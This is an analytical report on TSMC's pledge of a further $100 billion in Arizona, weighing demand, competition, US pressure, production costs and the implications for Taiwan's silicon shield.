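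Reports of the October call disagree on whether TSMC expects supply to become even tighter in 2027. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, says it does. But 郑 reports that Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), relaying a report by The Register, also says that TSMC gave no direct answer. The shortage clearly continued, but these reports don't establish that TSMC firmly expects a worse one in 2027.

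On 23 November Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, told a government meeting that short-term fluctuations had not changed the industry's growth trend. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026), advanced capacity was still short of demand. Taiwan's premier had called the meeting to support confidence in the economy, so Hou had reason to be reassuring.

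Wei's comments about packaging are more convincing. He told analysts in July that he welcomed a competitor's packaging technology because TSMC's own capacity was so tight, and companies seldom welcome competition for business they could handle themselves. The packaging shortage means that extra wafers alone can't satisfy demand for AI processors, which is presumably one reason TSMC included packaging plants in the Arizona pledge.

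### Dependence on a few buyers

TSMC's largest customer accounted for 19% of its revenue in 2025. If that customer had halved its orders, TSMC would have lost almost a tenth of its revenue, but depreciation on its machines would have stayed the same.

In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research said that TSMC seemed to depend more on its top five customers than ever before. Wei replied that this was "not our concern". He said that he was happy to see customers grow and that many new companies were entering the AI industry.

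His answer is reasonable for competition between chip designers. If Nvidia lost an order to Broadcom, TSMC would probably still make the chip. A general fall in AI spending would be much more harmful because it would reduce orders from most of these designers at once. New AI companies offer limited protection against that, since many rent computing from the same cloud providers or depend on them for investment.

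### Debt and circular finance

Some chip suppliers now help fund the demand for their own chips. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI company. The AI company spends $8 billion of it renting computers, and the owner of the computers spends $6 billion on the designer's processors. The designer then reports $6 billion of sales that its own investment made possible. The arrangement may work well if the AI company eventually earns enough from its users. If it doesn't, the sales will stop and the investment may lose its value at the same time.

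Fontanelli asked whether TSMC might start financing its customers, or their customers, in this way. Wei said TSMC had not done so so far because the existing model was working. TSMC therefore avoids direct losses on these investments, but it would still lose orders if the money ran out.

Morningstar argued in July that investors were too worried about data-centre financing. It conceded that Nvidia's revenue-sharing scheme "may sound alarming", but noted that smaller companies renting out AI processors spend far less than Microsoft, Alphabet and other large cloud providers.

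The biggest providers were also on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It also said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

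Large cloud providers can borrow for good reasons, and most have profitable older businesses that can help repay the debt. The Bank warned about financial stability and did not predict a fall in chip orders. Even so, its warning weakens Morningstar's argument, because size protects a company less when it relies on bond investors to keep lending.

In October, similar worries about AI funding and higher interest rates drove down Asian chip shares on the day of TSMC's call. TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of slowing demand. It said it considers cloud providers' finances as well as their spending, construction and power supply, and that its estimate of demand still exceeded supply, according to 박. This answers the charge that TSMC simply accepts customers' plans, but the company has not said how far interest rates would have to rise, or AI revenue fall short, before it changed its estimate.

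### Power and unfinished data centres

Cloud providers need buildings and electricity before they can use the processors they buy. In June, after the shareholders' meeting, Wei named power and chip capacity as the main bottlenecks in AI, according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026). As of that month, construction had begun on only half of the US data centres due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews.

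TSMC says it already accounts for power shortages, building delays, and limited packaging and memory when it plans capacity. Sending teams to American sites was a sensible precaution, and they could have discovered delays that customers preferred not to mention. But TSMC has not published how many sites they visited or what they found at each.

TSMC's inventory figures don't settle the matter either. Inventory fell from 87 days in the second quarter to 82 days in the third, but this counts only what TSMC still holds. TSMC has already recorded the unused processors in a customer's warehouse as sales.

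Most delayed data centres will probably still need their chips once they open, so delays are more likely to push TSMC's sales into a later year than to eliminate them. That could still be expensive, because TSMC would have to bear the depreciation on idle machines in the meantime.

### The $100 billion plan of 2021

TSMC last made a forecast of this kind in April 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. It said it would invest $100 billion over three years, mainly because it expected strong demand from 5G phones and high-performance computing. Demand for phones and personal computers then weakened, and TSMC changed its yearly budgets.

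| Year | Budget set in January | Last revised budget | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25 billion to $28 billion | About $30 billion | $30.0 billion |
| 2022 | $40 billion to $44 billion | About $36 billion | $36.3 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion to $36 billion | About $32 billion | $30.4 billion |

The three years add up to about $97 billion, only 3% less than planned. This agrees with the $167 billion that TSMC gave in January 2026 for its capex over the five years to 2025. However, in October 2022 TSMC cut that year's budget by about $6 billion from the midpoint of its original range. It attributed roughly half of the cut to a weaker outlook and the rest to late deliveries of machines.

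TSMC was less successful at predicting when customers would need the new capacity. According to its annual reports, it shipped the equivalent of 15.3 million 12-inch wafers in 2022 but only 12.0 million in 2023. It could make about 16 million a year, so about a quarter of its capacity was idle in 2023. Its gross margin fell from 59.6% to 54.4%.

Sales recovered in 2024, and by 2026 TSMC was short of advanced capacity. Much of what it had built in 2021–2023 proved useful, but the AI boom that helped fill it had hardly begun when TSMC made the plan. The outcome is better evidence that TSMC can adapt to a mistaken forecast than that it can predict demand several years ahead.

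TSMC could withstand a slump as large as the one in 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, depreciation on production equipment was 14.5% of revenue, and gross margin was 67.7%. If sales had been 22% lower, as wafer shipments were in 2023, depreciation would have risen to about 18.6% of revenue, reducing gross margin by about four percentage points. Other fixed costs would have reduced it further. The drop in margin would also be larger once TSMC begins to depreciate the machines it is buying now.

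A future slump could be more troublesome than the one in 2023 if it came from AI. In 2023, demand for phones and personal computers was weak, but AI was starting to grow. TSMC now depends so heavily on high-performance computing that its other markets could not make up for a serious fall in AI orders, and consumer demand was weak again in 2026.

TSMC's assurances about steady spending also deserve some caution. According to VectorShift, management said in October 2025 that capex was unlikely to drop significantly in any year and that revenue should keep growing faster than capex. But capex fell by 16% in 2023, and in 2026 it is due to rise by 47 to 56%, while TSMC expects revenue to grow by 44%.

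In 2022 TSMC cut a yearly budget within nine months of setting it, even though it had promised to invest $100 billion by a particular date. The Arizona pledge has no deadline, and Morningstar suspects TSMC left one out in case the AI expansion slows temporarily.

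## How far competition explains the pledge

TSMC did not give competition as a reason for its Arizona pledge, either on the call of 16 July 2026 or in an interview with Reuters four days later. Its executives discussed rivals on both occasions, but in answer to other questions. Competition could still have been a motive. Intel, Samsung and a new venture called TeraFab all plan to make advanced chips in the United States, and TSMC has more orders than it can fill.

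### What TSMC said about its rivals

The closest statement to a competitive reason came from UBS analyst Sunny Lin, who called the investment "pretty important for you to secure the business in the US", according to TSMC's transcript. Wei did not address this, replying that the trend was strong enough to justify another $100 billion. He had already said in his prepared remarks that the new fabs were meant to support "strong multi-year demand from our leading US Customers".

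Later in the call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether pressure from competitors affected how much capacity TSMC builds. He argued that a market leader should not want to leave its customers short of supply for long. "Every time when we think about business, we consider the competition," Wei said. "That's number one." The question was about TSMC's overall capacity, and neither man mentioned Arizona. Wei may also have meant only that competition was the first of several steps, because he went straight on to the next ones. A few minutes earlier, he had said that TSMC's "number one" was its customers' success.

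Chief financial officer Wendell Huang told Lee and Blanchard of Reuters on 20 July that TSMC made the pledge because it was "very happy" with its progress in Arizona and expected strong demand for years. He said of the company's rivals, "Our competitors are good, but we are even better", and added that TSMC did not intend to "leave anything on the table". He was defending TSMC's business model in general, but the last remark suggests that the company wants every order it can win.

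TSMC gave the same explanation for its previous $100 billion pledge. At a press conference in Taiwan on 6 March 2025, Wei said that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity through 2027, according to unwire.hk (2025). He also attributed the plants in Japan and Germany to customer demand. This may well be true each time, but a reason that TSMC gives for every overseas fab can't explain why it chose a particular place or date.

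### Intel, Samsung and TeraFab

Intel has the strongest official backing of the three. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Intel makes chips with its 18A process in Chandler, across the Phoenix area from TSMC's site. 18A already puts the power wiring on the back of the chip, which TSMC plans to do for the first time with A16 in 2027.

Intel has found it hard to attract outside customers. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would use 18A for one of its chips. But in July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might halt its next process, 14A, unless a large customer committed to it. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel without ordering any of its own processors from Intel's fabs. Even so, Wei described Intel as a formidable competitor on the April 2026 call, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *TSMC's CEO Calls Intel a Formidable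 Competitor*.

Samsung makes memory as well as processors for other companies, and the AI boom has made memory extremely profitable. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of one memory company's 86% gross margin. Memory profits could help Samsung pay for its fab in Taylor, Texas. The fab has one large known order, a $16.5 billion contract that Samsung disclosed in July 2025 and that runs to the end of 2033. Elon Musk said the customer was his company, Tesla. The contract averages about $2 billion a year, roughly 1% of the revenue TSMC expects in 2026.

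TeraFab is a project of Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Musk. The companies want chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Intel announced in April that it would join, and Bloomberg reported the same month that the TeraFab team had asked Samsung for help.

In August the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026) put the cost of TeraFab's first phase in Texas at $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that a 2nm fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would cost $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, $16.8 billion would pay for a capacity of roughly 10,000 to 13,000 wafers a month, or less if it also has to cover the packaging lines Musk wants on the site. Wei said in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to ramp up, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). If work on TeraFab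 began in August, its first phase would therefore reach full production between 2030 and 2032.

None of this yet amounts to a large loss of business for TSMC. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said on the July call that several American companies were apparently talking to Samsung and Intel, but named no companies or orders.

### How an Arizona pledge could keep customers

American chip designers that want local production can consider Intel and Samsung as well as TSMC. TSMC's promise of more 2nm fabs in Arizona gives them a reason to wait for TSMC. The promise matters most for chips due in the 2030s, because designers have to choose a process years before production starts.

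A long shortage is dangerous for TSMC because adapting a chip to a second foundry is largely a one-off cost. Suppose, for illustration, that adapting a chip costs a designer $600 million and that the designer loses $20,000 of profit on every wafer it cannot get.

| Missing wafers a month | Profit lost a year | Time needed to recover $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1.2 billion | 6 months |
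| 500 | $120 million | 5 years |

If the designer is short 5,000 wafers, it should clearly hire a second foundry, provided that foundry has spare capacity and good yields. But the chip would probably be obsolete before the change paid for itself if only 500 were missing. TSMC can therefore keep the customer without filling every order, as long as the customer expects the shortage to be small or brief.

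The July pledge does little to reassure a designer planning a chip for 2031, who needs a date and a number of wafers. TSMC published neither, though it may have told its largest customers more in private.

TSMC's expansion could also leave its rivals short of ASML's EUV machines. Chan asked whether competitors might claim more of the future supply and build large fabs of their own. Wei had just compared choosing a foundry with buying milk, and Chan said he hoped TSMC would "buy more milk so other people cannot get it".

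But TSMC reserves machines by placing orders, which it pays for from its yearly budgets, so an undated pledge does not reserve any. ASML's planned expansion should also make it harder for one buyer to shut out the others. TeraFab's staff have already asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times, according to a Bloomberg report quoted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki (2026).

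### How long it takes to change foundry

Wei told Chan that nobody can change foundries quickly. He said the process takes about five years, from the first test chips to high-volume production. If so, a customer that began in July 2026 could not move much business before 2031, and TSMC had little to fear in the short term.

Five years is probably an overestimate for some customers, because Wei included the time needed to prepare capacity. A designer that goes to a foundry with a working fab and spare capacity can skip much of that preparation time. TSMC says designers start working with it at least two to three years before production.

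Customers that already know both foundries can move faster still. Samsung made the phone processor that Qualcomm launched in December 2021, and TSMC made the improved version that followed about six months later. Qualcomm must have started preparing well before the first launch, but it did not need five years between the two chips. Tesla also divides its work between the two foundries, which Musk said in October 2025 would both make its AI5 chip in the United States.

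TSMC therefore has good reason to stop customers from qualifying a second foundry at all, since each later move becomes easier. The timing of the pledge also makes more sense if switching takes the five years Wei describes, because customers' decisions in 2026 will then affect their orders in the early 2030s, when most of the new Arizona fabs are likely to open.

Wei told Chan that foundries win business through technology, manufacturing and customer trust. Trust is harder for Intel and Samsung to win than for TSMC because both sell chips of their own, and they cannot easily overcome that disadvantage by building fabs.

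### Why Wei welcomes Intel's packaging

Packaging is the part of TSMC's business most clearly open to a rival. Intel's EMIB technology connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so the module does not need one large interposer under them all. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, mainly to improve the power supply. Arthur Lai of Macquarie said on the July call that it was gaining traction.

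Wei hoped it would succeed, because Intel could help TSMC sell more wafers by packaging some of them. Wafers bring in most of TSMC's revenue, so letting Intel do some of the packaging is worthwhile while TSMC is short of packaging capacity.

Haas Liu of Bank of America raised a longer-term concern, which Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, understood as asking whether packaging could help Intel enter the wafer business. Wei said packaging and making wafers were entirely different. If they weren't, he argued, TSMC would also have to treat ASE, a large packaging company, as a rival in making wafers.

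The comparison with ASE is weak because Intel can offer its packaging customers a leading-edge fab, and ASE has none. A designer that uses EMIB-T will get to know Intel's engineers and learn whether Intel delivers on time. Wei may have been making the best of a situation he could not change, since TSMC has no spare packaging capacity to win those orders back. Even so, a company that was expanding in Arizona mainly to keep Intel out would hardly wish Intel's packaging well. TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant is also some years from opening, so Intel has time to establish itself.

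### TSMC's talks with TeraFab

TSMC's attitude to TeraFab changed during 2026. In April, according to the report quoted on SemiWiki, Wei called both Tesla and Intel competitors and said he was "highly confident" of competing for the business. In August he merely wished Musk well. Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026) reported that by 5 October TSMC and Musk were in early talks about a role for the company in Texas.

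Wei confirmed the talks on the 15 October call. This was TSMC's first public acknowledgement of them, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*. Wei said that TSMC was discussing with the customer whether it could use TeraFab's capacity. TSMC was open to various ownership structures, including a joint venture, but insisted on operating any fab itself.

Musk wants nearly the opposite. Reuters reported on 7 October that he intended his own companies to build and run TeraFab, though TSMC could sublet part of it. Three days later he told a gathering of Tesla fans that he would start with standard machines, modify them to work faster and design new ones wherever production got stuck.

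People in the chip industry told iNews24 that manufacturers fear this kind of cooperation could give away their know-how and help a customer become a competitor. Wei did not mention this risk in October, but his condition would protect TSMC against it. The two sides had not reached an agreement, and control of the fab is hard to compromise on.

At the same time, TSMC was considering a site of its own in Texas and had sent a team there, but had not decided whether to build. Wei said the company was looking beyond Arizona because its large American customers kept asking for capacity and the US government was offering help (黃, 2026, *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？*).

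The talks can support either view of TSMC's motives. Running the fab would be a shrewd defensive move, since it would turn a possible competitor into a source of capacity and probably reduce Intel's part in the project. But TSMC's firm condition suggests that it could walk away. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that supply chain sources heard the whole October call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power.

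### Demand, rivals, Washington and the risk to Taiwan

Demand best explains why TSMC is expanding now. Pressure from Washington probably better explains why so much of the expansion is in Arizona and why TSMC announced it as one very large sum. Competition gave TSMC another reason not to leave orders unfilled. TSMC itself seems to have cared least about spreading risk away from Taiwan.

| Evidence | Supports | Weakens |
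|---|---|---|
| TSMC raised its 2026 budget on the day of the pledge, when the tariff threat was weaker than in January | Demand | US pressure |
| TSMC pledged $100 billion in both March 2025 and July 2026, although its demand forecasts had changed greatly | US pressure | Demand |
| TSMC considered higher prices and welcomed Intel's packaging | Demand | Competition |
| TSMC is building most of its new facilities in Taiwan | US pressure as the reason for Arizona | Spreading risk |

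TSMC's own statements suggest that government pressure may have played some part. In June, Wei told shareholders that the US government kept encouraging TSMC to invest, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported, and in October he again mentioned Washington alongside customers. Huang's denial of a government role is therefore too strong. He told the BBC, also in June, that TSMC built abroad because customers wanted it to and that "It's not the request of government", according to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (2026).

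The two motives are also hard to separate because customers face political pressure too. If Apple or Nvidia asks for Arizona wafers partly to avoid tariffs or please the president, TSMC can truthfully call this customer demand. A customer that paid extra for Arizona wafers when no tariff applied would show that it valued local supply for its own sake, but TSMC does not publish prices by site.

Strong demand can push TSMC abroad even without political pressure, because the company is short of building land at home. Huang told Lee and Blanchard, "Land is a scarce resource in Taiwan," and said TSMC would use whatever became available for its newest technologies. This helps explain why TSMC needs overseas sites for other production, but not why Arizona should get so many more of them than Japan, where it is also building a 3nm fab.

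TSMC's pricing is some of the best evidence against competition as the main motive. According to The Next Web, TrendForce reported in May that the company was considering raising 3nm wafer prices by 15% in the second half of 2026, with another 5 to 10% increase expected in 2027. Together these would raise the price by 21 to 27%. A company that expected to lose customers soon would be unlikely to plan such increases.

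TSMC could apparently charge even more than it does. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it. He presented this restraint as a matter of partnership and trust, but it also gives customers less reason to look for another foundry.

Competition probably affects the amount TSMC builds in a similar way. If TSMC had no rivals, it could respond to a shortage by raising prices and making customers wait, and it would still get most of the orders later. Because customers can turn to Intel and Samsung, TSMC might lose some of those orders for good. That gives it a reason to build more worldwide, as Wei's answer to Hariharan suggests. Competition explains the choice of Arizona less well, although all three rivals have or plan fabs in the United States.

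TSMC still starts new nodes in Taiwan, and Huang said that it can consider transferring them only after they have stabilised. In October, Wei said TSMC would build 13 facilities in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six elsewhere, according to 郑. That would put about 70% of them in Taiwan. If TSMC mainly wanted protection against a war or earthquake there, it would probably move its newest production and much of its research abroad.

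TSMC also put off packaging in Arizona for years, even though chips made there offer little protection if they have to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Its customers may worry more about Taiwan than TSMC does, and they would respond by asking it for American capacity. TSMC would be reluctant to cite the risk to Taiwan in public, because people there fear losing the industry. Its building plans are therefore better evidence than its silence, and they suggest that Arizona is at most partial insurance against that risk.

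## What Arizona production costs and how much stays in Taiwan

A wafer made in Arizona costs TSMC more than the same wafer made in Taiwan, but the company has never published the difference. Outside estimates of the difference range from less than 10% to about 50%, largely because they measure different things. Yields explain little of the gap. Wei said in January 2026 that defect density in Arizona was "almost equal to Taiwan", according to TSMC's transcript.

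### Estimates from under 10% to 50%

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, gave the highest figure in 2022, saying that production cost about 50% more in the United States than in Taiwan. He based this on a plant near Portland that TSMC had run since the 1990s, which is a poor guide to a large new site because it was small and made older chips.

*Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that building a new fab and running it for ten years cost roughly 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. It attributed 40 to 70% of America's disadvantage to other governments' incentives. The association represents American chipmakers, which wanted subsidies.

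The lowest estimate covers only wafer processing. In March 2025, G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights said that processing a wafer cost TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan. He reasoned that machines, which have the same price everywhere, account for well over two-thirds of the cost, while labour accounts for less than 2%.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost her company between 5% and 20% more. This is the best figure for what a customer pays, but it doesn't show TSMC's own costs, because TSMC may absorb part of the difference.

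### Where the extra cost comes from

TSMC has mainly blamed construction for the higher cost of producing in Arizona. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said in January 2023 that buildings and their installations could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He cited labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and the time needed to learn. Exyte, which builds fabs, puts US construction costs at only about twice Taiwan's.

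The table uses the same illustrative fab as before, which makes 30,000 wafers a month and has $16 billion of equipment and, in Taiwan, $4 billion of buildings. It assumes that labour costs three times as much in Arizona as in Taiwan and that materials and other items cost about 10% more.

| Cost per wafer | Taiwan | Arizona, buildings at 2 times the cost | Arizona, buildings at 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
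| Equipment | $8,900 | $8,900 | $8,900 |
| Buildings | $1,100 | $2,200 | $5,000 |
| Labour | $300 | $900 | $900 |
| Materials, power and other | $4,700 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Total | $15,000 | $17,200 | $20,000 |
| Extra cost | – | 15% | 33% |

Changing just the assumption about buildings raises the gap from 15% to 33%, while tripling the cost of labour adds only 4%. Much of the disagreement between the published estimates may therefore come from how each treats construction.

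Scale affects the cost of a wafer more than wages do. If the cheaper Arizona fab ran at half its capacity, each wafer would cost about $28,300, nearly twice as much as in a full Taiwanese fab. Wei told analysts in January that a large cluster of fabs would raise productivity and lower costs. Suppliers also have more reason to open plants nearby when one customer runs several fabs. This is a sensible argument for expanding in Arizona if TSMC gets enough orders to fill the fabs.

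A 35% tax credit on all the equipment and buildings would save between $3,900 and $4,900 a wafer, which would bring the cost at the cheaper Arizona fab below that at the Taiwanese fab, and the cost at the more expensive Arizona fab roughly level with it. In practice, some of the spending won't qualify, and Taiwan gives chipmakers tax relief too. The law, as Congress amended it in 2025, also requires construction to begin by the end of 2026, a deadline that most of the facilities in the July pledge would probably miss unless Congress extends it.

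### Who pays

Customers pay part of the difference. Wei said in October that TSMC prices wafers by technology and place of production, as 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports. American taxpayers pay another part through the credit, and TSMC's shareholders bear the rest.

In March 2025, David Chuang of Isaiah Research doubted that TSMC would carry out its whole Arizona plan, because so much depended on what it could charge for American manufacturing (Lim, 2025, *TSMC’s $100 billion promise to invest in the U.S. won’t shake up*). TSMC appears able to charge quite a lot for AI processors. A 10% surcharge on a $25,000 wafer adds $2,500, or about $38 for each of 65 maximum-size dies, and somewhat more once defects are counted. A Blackwell processor contains two such dies and sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so Nvidia would hardly notice. A company that makes cheap phone chips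 would find the surcharge harder to absorb.

Strong demand has also made the extra cost easy for shareholders to overlook. In the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), TSMC said overseas fabs were lowering its gross margin, which was 59.5% that quarter. A year later, with more capacity abroad, the margin was 66.4%.

### What 2 to 4 points of margin are worth

In January, April and July 2026, TSMC forecast that new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early stages of their expansion and by 3 to 4 points later. On quarterly revenue of $40 billion, close to its actual second-quarter revenue, that would reduce gross profit by $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter at first and by $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion later.

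| Margin dilution | Gross profit lost in a quarter | Gross profit lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 3 points | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 4 points | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

The forecast of 2 to 4 percentage points refers to TSMC's company-wide margin, not to the extra cost of an Arizona wafer. It also includes fabs outside the United States.

Suppose overseas fabs bring in $2 billion of the $40 billion and the other fabs earn a gross margin of 70%. The overseas fabs' margin would have to be as low as 20% to reduce the company's margin by 2.5 points. They would be spending 80 cents to make a dollar's worth of chips, compared with 30 cents at the other fabs. If their costs were just 10% higher than at the other fabs, the company's margin would fall by only 0.15 points.

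TSMC does not publish overseas revenue, so the $2 billion is a guess. Still, a gap of less than 10% can't produce dilution of 2 points or more while overseas fabs are a small part of the business. Most of the dilution probably comes from the higher costs of new fabs, some of them not yet full, compared with Taiwanese plants whose machines TSMC has already written off. In the illustrative fab, a Taiwanese wafer costs about $6,100 once the equipment is written off, compared with $17,200 for a new Arizona fab.

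Dilution can also grow while the margin gap between overseas fabs and the others narrows, because the overseas fabs are supplying more of the company's revenue. If they later supplied 15% of revenue and lowered the company's margin by 3.5 points, their own margin would be about 23 points below that of the other fabs, compared with 50 points in the first example.

In October TSMC said margin dilution would be close to 2 points for all of 2026, the bottom of its early range, because of growth and lower costs. It expected 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs start up, according to 张. TSMC can afford that at its current margins. In a slump, the overseas fabs would hurt margins more, because they have the most depreciation left to record.

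### Workers, water and power

TSMC employed more than 3,500 people in Arizona in July 2026. In 2024, about half of its roughly 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan, according to The New York Times. Relocating engineers is expensive, but the main difficulty is finding enough people with the right experience, especially while TSMC installs machines in one fab and runs another.

Water is scarce in Phoenix, and fabs use a lot of it to rinse wafers. TSMC told CNBC in 2024 that its first fab would need about 4.7 million gallons a day and would recycle about 65% of it. The fab would then need about 1.6 million gallons of new water a day. TSMC is building a treatment plant that should raise the recycled share to about 90% from 2028. At that rate, ten fabs of the same size would need around 5 million gallons of new water a day.

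TSMC told CNBC that its first Arizona fab would use 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of about 120 megawatts. Ten such fabs would need 1.2 gigawatts, nearly the output of one of the three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear plant west of Phoenix. The actual figure would probably be higher because newer nodes need more processing steps.

TSMC also has a power problem in Taiwan. When an analyst asked in January whether data centres would have enough electricity, Wei answered, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first." He said he needed plenty of it to expand without limits. S&P Global estimated that TSMC used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2023. Arizona gives TSMC a second grid to draw power from, although water and skilled workers are scarcer there.

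### Thirteen facilities in Taiwan

TSMC plans to build 13 new leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) counts 12 facilities in Arizona, but that total includes the fab already running and has no completion date.

Wei's October forecast of five or six new facilities outside Taiwan is a better guide to the next few years. Before July, TSMC had already announced enough projects to reach that number, including Arizona's second, third and fourth fabs and first packaging plant, the second fab in Japan and the fab in Germany. If Wei was counting these, his forecast includes almost nothing from the July pledge.

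TSMC is also expanding its plans in Taiwan. In October it added another 3nm fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. A 3nm fab already planned there is due to start a year earlier. TSMC also expected to more than double its annual N2 output in 2027. N2 is in volume production only in Taiwan, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

### Whether Arizona will still hold 30%

Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's 2nm and more advanced capacity once the announced fabs are complete, according to the company's latest published figure. Wei first gave that figure in April 2025, and Jeff Su repeated it in January 2026. The Arizona Commerce Authority's July announcement, as published by the City of Phoenix, included the same figure.

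The pledge therefore did not change the official share, although it should have changed the calculation behind it. Of the six fabs planned before July, four were for N2 and newer nodes. If those four make up 30% of TSMC's capacity at those nodes and all fabs are the same size, TSMC would have about 9.3 such fabs outside Arizona.

| Arizona fabs for N2 and newer | Equivalent fabs elsewhere | Arizona's share |
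|---|---|---|
| 4 (before July) | 9.3 | 30% |
| 8 (four added in July) | 9.3 | 46% |
| 8 | 18.7 | 30% |

The table follows the Arizona Commerce Authority, which counts all four additions in the July pledge as fabs. On that count, TSMC would have to double its capacity elsewhere to keep the share at 30%. If one of the four is a packaging plant, as a US official suggested, a 75% expansion would be enough. Taiwan's 13 facilities might provide much of the expansion, though some are packaging plants. It is also quite possible that the July release reused an old sentence. TSMC has not said which explanation is correct.

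The 30% also leaves out N3, N4 and older nodes, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. In a broader forecast in January 2026, economics minister Kung Ming-hsin expected Taiwan to hold 85% of capacity for 5nm and newer chips in 2030 and the United States 15%, then 80% and 20% by 2036. Even with ten fabs in Arizona, TSMC's American operations would remain considerably smaller than those in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional USD100 billion investment into Arizona fabs*.

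### How far Arizona has to lag

Taiwan limits the technology that its chipmakers may use abroad. For years officials described the limit as "N-1", meaning an overseas fab must be at least one generation behind Taiwan. In November 2025 Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, described it as "N-2", or two generations. The technology TSMC may use in Arizona depends on both the required gap and how generations are counted.

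The table counts full generations and compares Arizona with the newest node in volume production in Taiwan at the same time.

| Node in Arizona | Start in Arizona | Newest node in Taiwan | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | Late 2024 | N3 | 1 |
| N3 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | N2 | 1 |
| N2 | By the end of the decade (planned) | A14, from 2028 | 1 |

All three satisfy N-1 if TSMC starts N2 in Arizona after A14 enters production in Taiwan, but none satisfies N-2 by this count. TSMC has introduced its last few generations about three years apart, so the successor to A14 might arrive around 2031. A strict two-generation rule would keep N2 out of Arizona until then, which is later than TSMC plans.

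Under a looser count that includes nodes in development, N3 would be two generations behind A14, which TSMC expects to begin producing on a trial basis in 2027. N2 would also be two behind A14 if officials treated A16 as a generation of its own. Taiwan's government has approved the Arizona investments so far, so it presumably accepts one of these readings or will make exceptions.

TSMC's practices have delayed Arizona production more than the N-1 rule has. N3 will reach Arizona almost five years after volume production began in Taiwan, although the rule would have permitted the move once N2 production started in Taiwan in late 2025. TSMC gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan, near its researchers. The rule will matter more if customers or Washington push TSMC to shorten the delay.

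### Why Arizona chips fly to Taiwan for packaging

TSMC planned its first Arizona fabs without a packaging plant of its own, and its CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, so it has had to send AI dies made in Phoenix there for packaging. Finished dies are light and valuable, so air freight adds little to their cost. Because TSMC had limited staff in Arizona, it made commercial sense to build the fabs first and use its existing packaging lines.

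But the arrangement does little for American supply security. Packaging is also growing as a share of TSMC's revenue, from about 8% in 2024 to slightly over 10% in 2025, and TSMC expected it to reach the low teens in 2026.

Amkor, an American packaging company, will probably be the first to package TSMC's chips in Arizona. It agreed in 2024 to do this work, and in October 2025 it began building a campus in Peoria, north-west of Phoenix, where it expects to start production in early 2028. TSMC's own first Arizona packaging plant is unlikely to open before 2029, since construction is not due to start until 2027.

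Some dies will probably still be flown to Taiwan after that, because local plants will need time to qualify each product. The largest modules may well enter production in Taiwan first, as new nodes do.

### The argument over the silicon shield

After the March 2025 pledge, the opposition Kuomintang warned that more American production would weaken the silicon shield, and the smaller Taiwan People's Party asked whether TSMC would soon move its most advanced technologies abroad. Lim reports that Chinese officials had already encouraged these fears by saying that TSMC might become the "United States Semiconductor Manufacturing Company".

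Kuo Jyh-huei, then economics minister, replied that the newest technologies would not move in the near term and that the investment was unrelated to tariffs. Hui He, research director at Omdia, pointed out that Taiwan still made 90% of TSMC's 5nm chips and all of its 3nm chips. She did not think American expansion would make Taiwan less important. Chuang said that American capacity "will always be lagging behind".

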